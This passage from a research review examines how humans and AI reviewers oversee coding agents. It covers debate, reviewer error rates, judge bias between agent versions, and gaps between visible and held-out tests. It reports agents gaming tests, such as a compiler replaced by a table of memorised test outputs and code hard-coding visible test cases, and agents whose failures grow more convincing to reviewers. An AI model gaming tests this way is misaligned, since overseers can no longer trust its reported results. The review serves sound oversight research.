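Better displays of an agent's work may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user. Their 12 participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right than with the old design. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

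Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). The researchers suggest that a failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success is enough to relax it.

This evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, because the 11 cases come from six people. The rate for silent defects that came before the round's visible failure was 39%, so a recent failure seems to have helped only a little. Most of the contrast comes from the very low rate after the gap. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because by the second round everyone had already seen a failure in the first.

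### Did seeing the results help?

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51.4% of the silent defects, up from 27.8%. The table shows how many cases reached each stage.

| | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
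| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better. When they exposed the defect, they recognized it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

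Seeing the results may have caused this improvement. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. But every participant saw their results, so there is no group to compare them with. Practice with the interface and this type of task could also have caused the improvement. Participants might also have become more suspicious of everything, which would raise the catch rate without improving their judgment. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report the over-rejection rate (how often participants "fixed" code that was already correct), which would help to settle this. Participants' confidence did not become a better guide to whether they were right, since their average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed (4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second).

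A better experiment would show the results to a random half of the participants. If the results accounted for the whole 24-point improvement, the experiment would need about 63 second-round cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting their effect. If they accounted for only 12 points, it would need more than four times as many cases.

Studies of AI advice suggest that feedback changes how much people rely on an AI more than it improves their judgment. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes two experiments in which people made predictions with an AI's help. Showing people the outcomes made their predictions slightly more accurate, but the effect was statistically significant in only one experiment and small compared with the increase in their reliance on the AI.

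In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answers as they went along, and within a few rounds they adjusted how much they relied on the AI to match its accuracy. However, they were no more likely to follow true advice than false advice, which suggests that they were poor at judging whether a particular answer was right. An overseer who learns only that an agent is often wrong will reject more of its good work as well as more of its bad work.

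### Judging a debate between AIs

If people can't find the flaw in an AI's work themselves, a second AI might point it out. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with factual claims in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten areas of science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022, and the false one was that it became only the first petascale computer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

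The human judges were not experts, and the researchers withheld the correct answer from them. The AI debaters' only advantage over the judges was their greater knowledge and ability, whereas in some earlier debate experiments the debaters could also read a text that the judge could not see. The researchers divided 507 people among debate and several other procedures. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. Each chose a statement before and after the debate, so the researchers could separate what the judges learned from what they already knew.

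Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, so their final accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points and isn't clearly better than chance. Under consultancy, with only one AI arguing, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The nine-point gap between the two final accuracies could also be due to chance.

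Combining several judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confidence also predicted accuracy better here than in *Looks Fine to Me*. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all the judges in that analysis.

The AI judges had mixed results after reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Three other large models showed no significant change, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. All the large models were still far more accurate than the human judges. Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, which would leave the models little to learn from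 a debate.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed the AI judges to start with a general belief about the topic, which was false in half the cases. This lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60%, slightly above the human judges' final accuracy, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4. A model told to believe something false may keep that belief because it is following instructions, so the study doesn't establish that people learn more from debates than AIs do. The reference outcomes are also less certain because no outside experts checked the statements.

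### Professional review

These designs can measure how often people accept faulty work. Experimenters who plant defects know which work is faulty, but the error rate then depends heavily on which defects they choose, as the range from 8% to 75% in *Looks Fine to Me* shows. Defects that models make on their own are more natural, but finding them takes a test suite or a human audit, either of which can be wrong.

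None of these experiments measures how well professionals review changes to large systems that they know. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers did much of their oversight before there was finished work to judge, by restricting what the agent could do, planning the task with it and watching it work. When they reviewed the finished code, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, which would let through every defect that the tests missed.

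*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 69% of whom agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 56% inspected the agent's code changes.

Nobody can calculate a catch rate from such accounts, because they include no reference outcomes. The rate could be higher than in the laboratory, since professionals know their own systems and can ask colleagues for help. It could also be lower, because a reviewer who only occasionally meets a defect may stop looking for them, whereas about half of the work that Wen and colleagues and Kaufman and Murali showed to participants was faulty. A company could measure its own rate by planting defects in its review queue, if it could reliably remove the ones its reviewers missed.

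## Experiments with AI reviewers

Unlike a person, an AI reviewer doesn't remember a patch it has already judged, so an experimenter can show it the same patch repeatedly with different evidence. Guo and colleagues did this with six models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. Their 154 GPT-5.4 traces are part of a set of 411, which also includes 59 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 198 in which an agent either submitted a correct patch or changed nothing.

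### What a reviewer needs to know

Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- Testimony comes from the agent, and includes its closing summary, its log and the output of any tests it ran.
- Structured evidence consists of notes that the review software compiles. They match parts of the patch to the task's requirements and list work that may be missing, but nobody has checked whether they are right.
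- Grounded evidence is the result of a check that the review software ran itself, such as a test.

Given only the issue and the patch, Llama accepted all nine patches with omissions in the 32-trace design set, and GPT-4.1 had a catch rate of 27%. Llama also accepted 64 of 137 submissions in which the agent had changed no code. None of the six models did best with the full trace added. A trace contains more information, but the reviewer still has to work out what the agent failed to do.

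Telling the reviewer what is missing solves this problem if the hint is correct. Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches, deleted part of the logic from each so that the code still ran, and named the missing piece in the notes. The catch rate rose from 7% to 100% for Llama and from 53% to 100% for GPT-4.1. But with real patches, the software has to guess what is missing, and it raises similar warnings about correct work. The table shows the results on the 122 held-out traces, 90 of them defective.

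| Reviewer | Catch, structured evidence | Over-rejection, structured evidence | Catch, official test results | Over-rejection, official test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

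With structured evidence, no reviewer's catch rate was more than ten percentage points above its over-rejection rate, so these reviewers could barely tell good patches from bad ones. They differed mainly in how often they rejected patches. Larger models were not consistently better, and using eleven votes instead of five changed the share of correct verdicts by only one to three percentage points on average.

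The last two columns report the condition in which Guo and colleagues showed the reviewer the results of the hidden tests. Those same tests supplied the labels, so GPT-4.1 could get every verdict right by copying the results, even if a test had wrongly failed a correct patch. The perfect score shows that a weak reviewer can act on a decisive check, but it is only an upper bound, because nobody can supply the official tests for new work.

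Some reviewers made errors even when they only had to copy the test result. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the correct patches even though its input showed that they had passed. In a follow-up, Guo and colleagues examined 198 of these mistaken rejections and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. Typically, the model wrote that the official tests had failed while quoting the line that showed a pass. The researchers recommend that software act on decisive results without having a model interpret them.

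In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested a case partway between these conditions. Their reviewer could read the hidden tests and the reference patch but could not run the tests. For each of 200 agent patches, half of them correct, it had to predict whether the patch would get the same test results as the reference patch. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time when it answered in a single reply, and 93% when it could explore the code and had to trace what each test would do before reaching a conclusion.

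The tracing matters because code can look equivalent when it isn't. Two Django patches both seemed to print a year as two digits, but one would have crashed because it called the function `format`, which Django had redefined in that file. Ugare and Chandra found that reading code carefully can often replace running a test. But their reviewer knew what the tests checked, which is the hardest thing for an ordinary reviewer to work out.

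### Reviewing without the official tests

Guo and colleagues also built a review system that uses only what a real user would have. It works through four stages and stops at the first one that gives a verdict:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. If static analysis, which inspects code without running it, finds an error that the patch introduced, reject.
3. Ask Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a test from the issue and the patch. Discard the test unless it fails on the old code because the requested behavior is missing. Then run it on the patched code, and accept if it passes or reject if it fails.
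4. If there is still no verdict, give the evidence to Llama, which may answer "uncertain".

On 121 of the held-out traces (one file was unavailable), the system reached a verdict 89% of the time. Its catch rate was 76% and its over-rejection rate 66%. A third of its verdicts were wrong. Since 89 of the 121 patches were defective, a reviewer who rejected every patch would have been wrong only 26% of the time. On the Gemini traces, the system's catch rate was 80% and its over-rejection rate 67%.

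The automatic checks settled only 36 cases. The other 85 went to Llama, the last stage, which produced 19 of the 21 false rejections.

The generated tests were much more useful when a patch failed them than when it passed. A patch that failed its generated test was defective 82% of the time, but a patch that passed was correct only 30% of the time. One test covers much less than an official suite. For one Django issue, the generated test checked a single part of the required behavior, and the agent's patch passed it but failed the official tests. Generated tests can also be too strict, and the reference patch failed one of them.

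About 30% of the held-out patches that changed any code were correct, roughly the same as the rate among patches that passed their tests. If the patches with usable tests were typical, a pass gave no information about whether a patch was correct, and a failure raised the probability of a defect from about 70% to 82%. The rates for passes and failures are rough, because the counts for the other stages leave at most 22 tests that could have decided a case.

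### Patches that have already passed

Many of the defective patches in these experiments would have failed the project's ordinary tests, but a reviewer is needed most for defective patches that pass them. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 Django patches by coding agents, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench. They labelled the patches using a stronger set of tests, SWE-ABS. After corrections, 55 patches were labelled wrong and 35 correct.

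Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the issue and the code, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no access to the internet, the scoring tests or the reference patch. The instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

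| Reviewer | False acceptance at low, medium and high effort | Over-rejection at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

More effort helped all three models, though the difference between low and high was not statistically significant for Sonnet. Opus made almost all of its gain by medium effort, while Sonnet gained more from the step to high. At low effort, Opus skipped its reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews and accepted the patch in all 18. Twelve of those patches were correct, so its low over-rejection rate partly reflects patches it accepted without reasoning.

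Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues calculated that about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, using Opus at medium effort as a reviewer would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

These reviewers made the opposite mistake from the system that ended with Llama, which rejected two thirds of the correct patches. Several differences might explain this: the Claude models are newer and could run code, their instructions discouraged minor objections, and obviously broken patches had already been removed. A reviewer's error rates therefore depend on the model, its instructions and the work it reviews, and can't be carried over to another setup.

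### How much of the error belongs to the labels

The high false acceptance rates depend on SWE-ABS being right. After collecting the verdicts, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules. Language models applied the rules, the three researchers each checked 30 patches, and Shen made the final decisions. Eleven labels changed:

- Eight wrong patches became correct. In seven cases the failing test checked a detail that the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. In the eighth, the test was broken.
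- Three correct patches became wrong, because the reference patch handled some input that they did not, although no test tried it.

The researchers already knew the verdicts when they changed the labels, and most of the changes favored the reviewers. For Opus at high effort, the false acceptance rate fell from 55% to 45% and the over-rejection rate from 17% to 6%. The preregistered conclusions about effort were the same under both sets of labels.

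The recheck did not settle whether the remaining wrong patches violated the issue or merely differed from the official fix. When Opus classified the 55 cases, it judged that the issue required the tested behavior in only six and did not require it in 32, and it was unsure about 14. The other three patches fail no test. As a reviewer at high effort, Opus had accepted 17 of the 32 patches but only one of the six. Without the 32, its false acceptance rate at high effort would be 35% (8 of 23), and the evidence that effort helps would no longer be statistically significant.

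The reviewers' comments support the idea that part of the disagreement is about requirements. In 111 of the 290 reviews where a Claude model accepted a wrong patch, it described the defect that made the patch wrong but decided that it didn't matter. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares. Claude models also classified the comments, and no person checked their work, so they may have had the same blind spots as the reviewers.

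Shen and colleagues also tested whether Opus remembered the official fixes. They gave it the text of each issue, with no code or tools, and asked it to write the fix. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced every changed line that the issue text did not already contain. Opus accepted wrong patches more often when it fully recalled the fix than when it only partly recalled it, although remembering the fix might be expected to help a reviewer notice when a patch departs from it. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches on fully recalled issues and 27% of those on partly recalled ones. At high effort, the figures were 57% and 31%.

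Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a patch with the fix it remembers and accept the patch if the two look similar, without checking it against the issue. They warn that the recalled issues could instead be harder to review. The split is also unstable, since a second run of the memory test moved nine of the 67 issues to a different group. They did not run the memory test on the two smaller models.

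### Comparing two versions of an agent

Developers often use an AI reviewer to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. They keep the reviewer fixed and compare how much of each version's work it accepts. Li (2026) explains in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* why this can give the wrong answer.

Suppose the reviewer accepts a share $a$ of an agent's correct patches and a share $f$ of its wrong ones, and a share $s$ of the agent's patches are correct. The share of patches that it accepts is then

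$$A = a\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

Write $J$ for $a_{\text{old}} - f_{\text{old}}$, the reviewer's ability to tell the old version's correct patches from its wrong ones. Subtracting the old version's $A$ from the new version's gives

$$A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} = J\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) + \delta$$

where

$$\delta = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})\,s_{\text{new}} + (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})\,(1 - s_{\text{new}})$$

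The first term is the real difference, shrunk by the factor $J$. This shrinkage, called attenuation, can't reverse a ranking on its own as long as $J$ is positive. The second term, $\delta$, is the error that depends on the version. It appears whenever the reviewer finds one version's work easier to judge than the other's, and it can be positive or negative.

In an invented example, an agent's old version writes correct patches 50% of the time and its new version 48%. The reviewer accepts 90% of the correct patches from both, but it accepts 60% of the old version's wrong patches and 70% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes tidier code. Overall, it accepts 75.0% of the old version's patches and 79.6% of the new version's, so the new version appears 4.6 percentage points better when it is actually two points worse.

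An obvious remedy is to measure the reviewer's error rates on the old version, where labels already exist, and use them to correct the new version's score with the Rogan–Gladen formula. In this notation, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{s}_{\text{new}} = \frac{A_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}}{J} = s_{\text{new}} + \frac{\delta}{J}$$

The correction removes the attenuation but enlarges the version-dependent error by dividing it by $J$. In the example, $\delta$ is 5.2 points and $J$ is 0.3, so the corrected estimate for the new version is 65.3%, which makes it appear 15.3 points better than the old one. The correction increases the error in the comparison from 6.6 points to 17.3.

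Li measured how often this happens using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all built on the same simple agent software with different models and settings. Three AI reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) judged the patches for 250 issues. The reviewers saw only the repository name, the issue and the patch. For the median agent, they accepted 40% to 66% of the patches that failed the tests.

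The reviewers ranked the 35 agents fairly well, but they were less reliable at comparing successive versions of an agent, which is the decision a developer would face. Li had chosen 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three reviewers. In eight of them, the reviewer found a statistically significant improvement where the test results were inconclusive, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests established. One change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its test score by 0.4 points, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a gain of 9.6 points. No reviewer confidently picked a version that the tests had shown to be worse.

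Correcting with the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. For these reviewers, the median $J$ was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction typically multiplied the version-dependent error by about three to five. The correction also magnifies sampling noise, but that explains only part of the increase. When Li simulated reviewers whose errors did not depend on the version, the correction increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with about five in the real data. For Claude Opus 5.5, which judged most of the patches before its service failed, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

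### Better agents, more convincing failures

The reviewers accepted failed patches more often from agents that solved more issues. Among failed patches for the same issue, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the worse half. Li later found the same pattern in eight agents built on different software, OpenHands, although these worked on the same 250 issues.

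If this holds generally, an overseer's measured error rates will come to understate its actual error rates as agents improve. It would also parallel Wen and colleagues' finding that people's false acceptance rate rose after training had made a model's programs more convincing. But Li's evidence is observational. The agents differ in their models, settings and release dates, and nobody has varied capability alone.

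Errors in the labels could also produce this pattern. If the tests wrongly fail more correct patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones, reviewers who accept those patches will appear to make more mistakes. To check, Li gave GPT-5.5 the reference patch and the tests and asked it to judge a sample of the patches. Among failed patches that most reviewers had accepted, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 23%, but it did not do so more often for stronger agents. But GPT-5.5 could be making the same mistakes as the reviewers. Li has prepared a blind review by two people, but neither has supplied any labels yet.

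Persuasive self-reports don't seem to be the cause. The reviewers in the main study never read the agents' closing messages. In a separate randomized experiment with 21 of the agents and 100 issues, Li added each agent's closing message to the patch. The average false acceptance rate changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Longer material from an agent, such as a full trace, might have a different effect.

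In another case, the reviewer's standard differed from the one used to score the reference outcome. τ-bench scores agents on simulated customer-service tasks by whether they leave the company's database in the right state. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was nine percentage points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The company's written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but this didn't affect its database score. GPT-6 Sol was instructed to consider the policy, and it cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. Its verdicts predicted the score poorly, but a company that cares about its policy might prefer them.

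Li recommends getting reference outcomes for both versions on a random sample of tasks and using the AI reviewer only as a supplement. The reviewer adds little when the two versions are close. With 80 sampled tasks from SWE-bench, adding the reviewers' verdicts narrowed the margin of error by about 5%.

### Reviewers that write their own checks

An overseer can also write a program that decides which solutions to accept. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, which involved calling tools, changing the state of a simulated system or fixing code. For each task, the model wrote a checking program without knowing which solutions it would be run on. The researchers then ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions with known labels, including valid alternatives to the reference solution, ordinary mistakes and deliberate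 attempts to trick the checker.

All 19 models wrote programs that were too strict. On average across tasks, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Programs by GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, rejected 95% of the invalid solutions and accepted 67% of the valid ones.

Much of this apparent strength against bad work comes from programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. In the detailed records, which cover nine of the models, these programs produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections. On a banking task, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program with a list of permitted tools that left out one the instructions allowed, a query for a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the program rejected them all.

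The models could test their programs before submitting them, but in the cases Yin and colleagues examined, these tests did not expose the error. Some models tried only solutions that fitted their own mistaken assumptions. Others submitted their programs without ever getting them to accept a correct solution. In a separate comparison, giving GPT-6 Astra more reasoning effort hardly changed its overall score, but the model used up its allowance for running code much more often (in 77 of 127 tasks instead of 4 under one setup).

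Yin and colleagues also needed to check the answers in their study. They began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original benchmarks' graders were faulty. In 35 of the 45 dropped tasks, the grader counted skipped tests as passes.

### Adding a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a form of debate with AI reviewers on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The programming solutions were scored by tests, and the puzzle solutions by an exact match with a hidden answer. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In the comparison condition, there was no critic.

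The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the weaker model's score by 14 to 16 points. The score averages how well the model identifies correct and incorrect solutions. For one pair, the gain halved to 7 points under a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from accepting fewer wrong answers. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the over-rejection rate hardly changed.

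In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that these pairs differed from the rest in two ways. The critic was no better than the reviewer at recognizing wrong answers, so it had nothing useful to add. The reviewer also mostly stopped checking for itself once a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts, GPT-OSS-20B had worked through the problem 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Instead, it summarized the critic's opinion and treated it as evidence. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which one matters more.

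When the critic helped, one critique was enough. Letting the two sides answer each other left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

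## Experiments that split tests into visible and held-out sets

An overseer who has no time to review an agent's code may accept whatever passes the tests. An experimenter can measure how misleading this is by using two test suites for the same task. The agent works with the visible suite, and the overseer may see its results too. The experimenter keeps the held-out suite for scoring. The difference between the two pass rates estimates how far the visible result overstates the quality of the work. In an extreme case, Wen and colleagues trained a model on two simple tests per problem and scored it on the full suite.

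### Two test suites for student programs

The practice of splitting tests this way comes from research on automated program repair. Before language models could write patches, tools such as GenProg repaired a faulty program by deleting code, or copying it from elsewhere in the program, until all the tests passed. Researchers often judged the resulting patch by those same tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) judged patches by a separate set of tests.

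The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs that students submitted in an introductory course. Each assignment had two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and the researchers produced the other with KLEE, a tool that generates tests to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

Using the instructor's tests, GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, each found patches that passed all of those tests for just under 60% of the programs that had failed at least one. The median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. When a program had already passed most of its tests, the patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

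One student's function was supposed to return the median of three numbers but failed one test in each suite. In this case GenProg used the six generated tests and found a patch that passed them all. The patched function returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. This gives the right answer for 8, 2, 6, but for 6, 2, 8 it returns 8 instead of 6. The patched function failed two of the instructor's seven tests, up from one before the patch.

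The size of the gap depended on which suite the researchers held out. Patches did much better when they were built on the instructor's tests and judged on the generated tests than the other way around. Patches also did worse on held-out tests when the tool had fewer visible tests. A gap therefore reflects differences between the two suites as well as the quality of the work.

The students' own fixes had a similar problem, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the tools' fixes. The students knew how many of the instructor's tests their program passed but never saw the tests, so they had little opportunity to tailor their code to specific tests. GenProg was only searching for code that passed, so a gap can evidently arise without any intention to cheat.

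### SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied the design to coding agents that build whole systems. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for the data format JSON, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in their reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a specification, some starter code and the visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The held-out tests combine those features. On average, a task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. The specification says that the features must work together, and the reference version passes both suites. The measure is

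$$\text{gap} = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{held-out pass rate}$$

One task is to build a database that supports SQL, a language for querying tables. The visible tests separately check commands such as `JOIN`, which combines two tables, `GROUP BY`, which sorts rows into groups, and `HAVING`, which filters the groups. A held-out test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by a column from the join, and then filter the groups. One agent wrote separate code for each command and passed every visible test. But its `GROUP BY` code couldn't find columns that `JOIN` had brought in, and the program passed only 35% of the held-out tests, a gap of 65 percentage points.

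Over roughly 2,000 runs, agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. An overseer who saw only the visible results could hardly have told the good programs from the bad ones.

Larger tasks had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues find that the 90th percentile, the value that one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. At that rate, it would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the connections between parts of a system multiply faster than tests of single features do. However, code length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and with just 30 tasks, a few unusually hard ones could have a large influence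 on the trend.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap. The agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under three search strategies.

A search strategy is the outer program that repeatedly prompts the agent to improve its code and chooses which version to develop further. Giving the search more steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. On a task to write a C compiler, the agent Codex first produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version contained almost no compiler. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out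 ones, and the search strategy selected it because its visible score was higher.

In an earlier study in the same paper, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the held-out score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that improved on the held-out one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100. They count every improvement on only the visible measure as reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a measure instead of doing what it is supposed to measure. This seems too broad, because if a kernel takes up only a small part of the training time, an agent could make it much faster without noticeably speeding up training.

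### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues also call the gap between visible and held-out tests the "reward hacking gap". But when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Most failures resembled the SQL example, in which they do not think the agent cheated on purpose.

SpecBench's main trends, on model strength and code length, could also result from inability rather than cheating. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent honestly revises its program until every visible test passes, but each feature still has a 5% chance of failing when the program uses it together with others. A held-out test that combines four features will pass with probability $0.95^4$, or 81%, which leaves a gap of 19 points. The gap grows to 34 points for a weaker agent with a 10% failure rate, and also for the first agent on a larger system where each test combines eight features.

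Four programs from SpecBench illustrate how differently a gap can arise:

| Program | Visible | Held-out | Gap in points | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features did not work together |
| C compiler with stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 | It memorized the visible tests |
| Earlier C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | It failed many tests of both kinds |
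| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | It accepted invalid programs |

Opus 4.6 wrote the last of these under human supervision, and the compiler's developers tested it against a large existing suite for C compilers. Nobody had optimized it for SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap can't come from gaming them. Almost all of the gap comes from 61 held-out tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid code, such as a `break` statement outside a loop. It passed over 97% of the tests that combine features in valid programs. Zhao and colleagues describe the gap as a form of reward hacking too, because the existing suite didn't check for such errors, but it could equally be an ordinary omission. The 61 tests also break the principle that held-out tests only combine features that the visible tests cover one at a time.

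The table also shows that a small gap doesn't mean a program works well. The earlier compiler has the smallest gap of the four but failed more than half of the held-out tests. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and Zhao and colleagues found zero gaps among compilers that didn't work at all.

The gap also differs from an overseer's false acceptance rate. If each of 100 programs passes the visible suite and fails one of 20 held-out tests, the average gap is only five points, but an overseer who trusts the visible suite accepts all 100 defective programs. None of these gap figures comes from an actual overseer's recorded verdicts.

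If the held-out tests are fair, the gap measures how far the visible score would mislead someone who relied on it, whatever the cause. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) similarly argues that, on benchmarks in general, an agent can follow every rule and still get a score that overstates its ability. The cause matters when deciding how to respond to the gap. Someone who suspects cheating might monitor the agent's steps, while someone who suspects inability might choose a better model or a smaller task.

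### The same gap from a cheat and a bug

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Their main experiment avoids this ambiguity. A model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the solution file and the file that checks it. The original check covers everything the task requires, so a model can pass with a wrong answer only by altering the problem or the check. The researchers can verify the arithmetic exactly.

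They then tested the trained models on ordinary programming problems, with up to three visible tests per problem and the rest hidden. Here a pass on the visible tests no longer proved that a solution was either correct or dishonest. On one problem, the function was supposed to compute a sum of squares according to certain rules. The model Qwen3-8B wrote code that began like this:

```python
if lst == [1, 2, 3]:
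    return 6
elif lst == [1, 4, 9]:
    return 14
```

On one problem, a model wrote a function that hard-coded the inputs and answers from the two visible tests and returned 0 for anything else. On another, the same model wrote a sensible general method for adjusting a list of numbers but did not set the smallest number to 1. The code passed the visible tests because all their lists already contained a 1. Khalifa and colleagues classify the first solution as reward hacking and the second as an ordinary bug, although both passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones.

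To make this distinction at scale, they used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to read each solution along with both sets of tests. It flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained on the arithmetic task, the share of flagged solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 4% to 41%. This is better evidence of cheating than a gap between visible and held-out test results, though it depends on how accurately GPT-5-nano flags solutions.

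### Do larger gaps indicate cheating?

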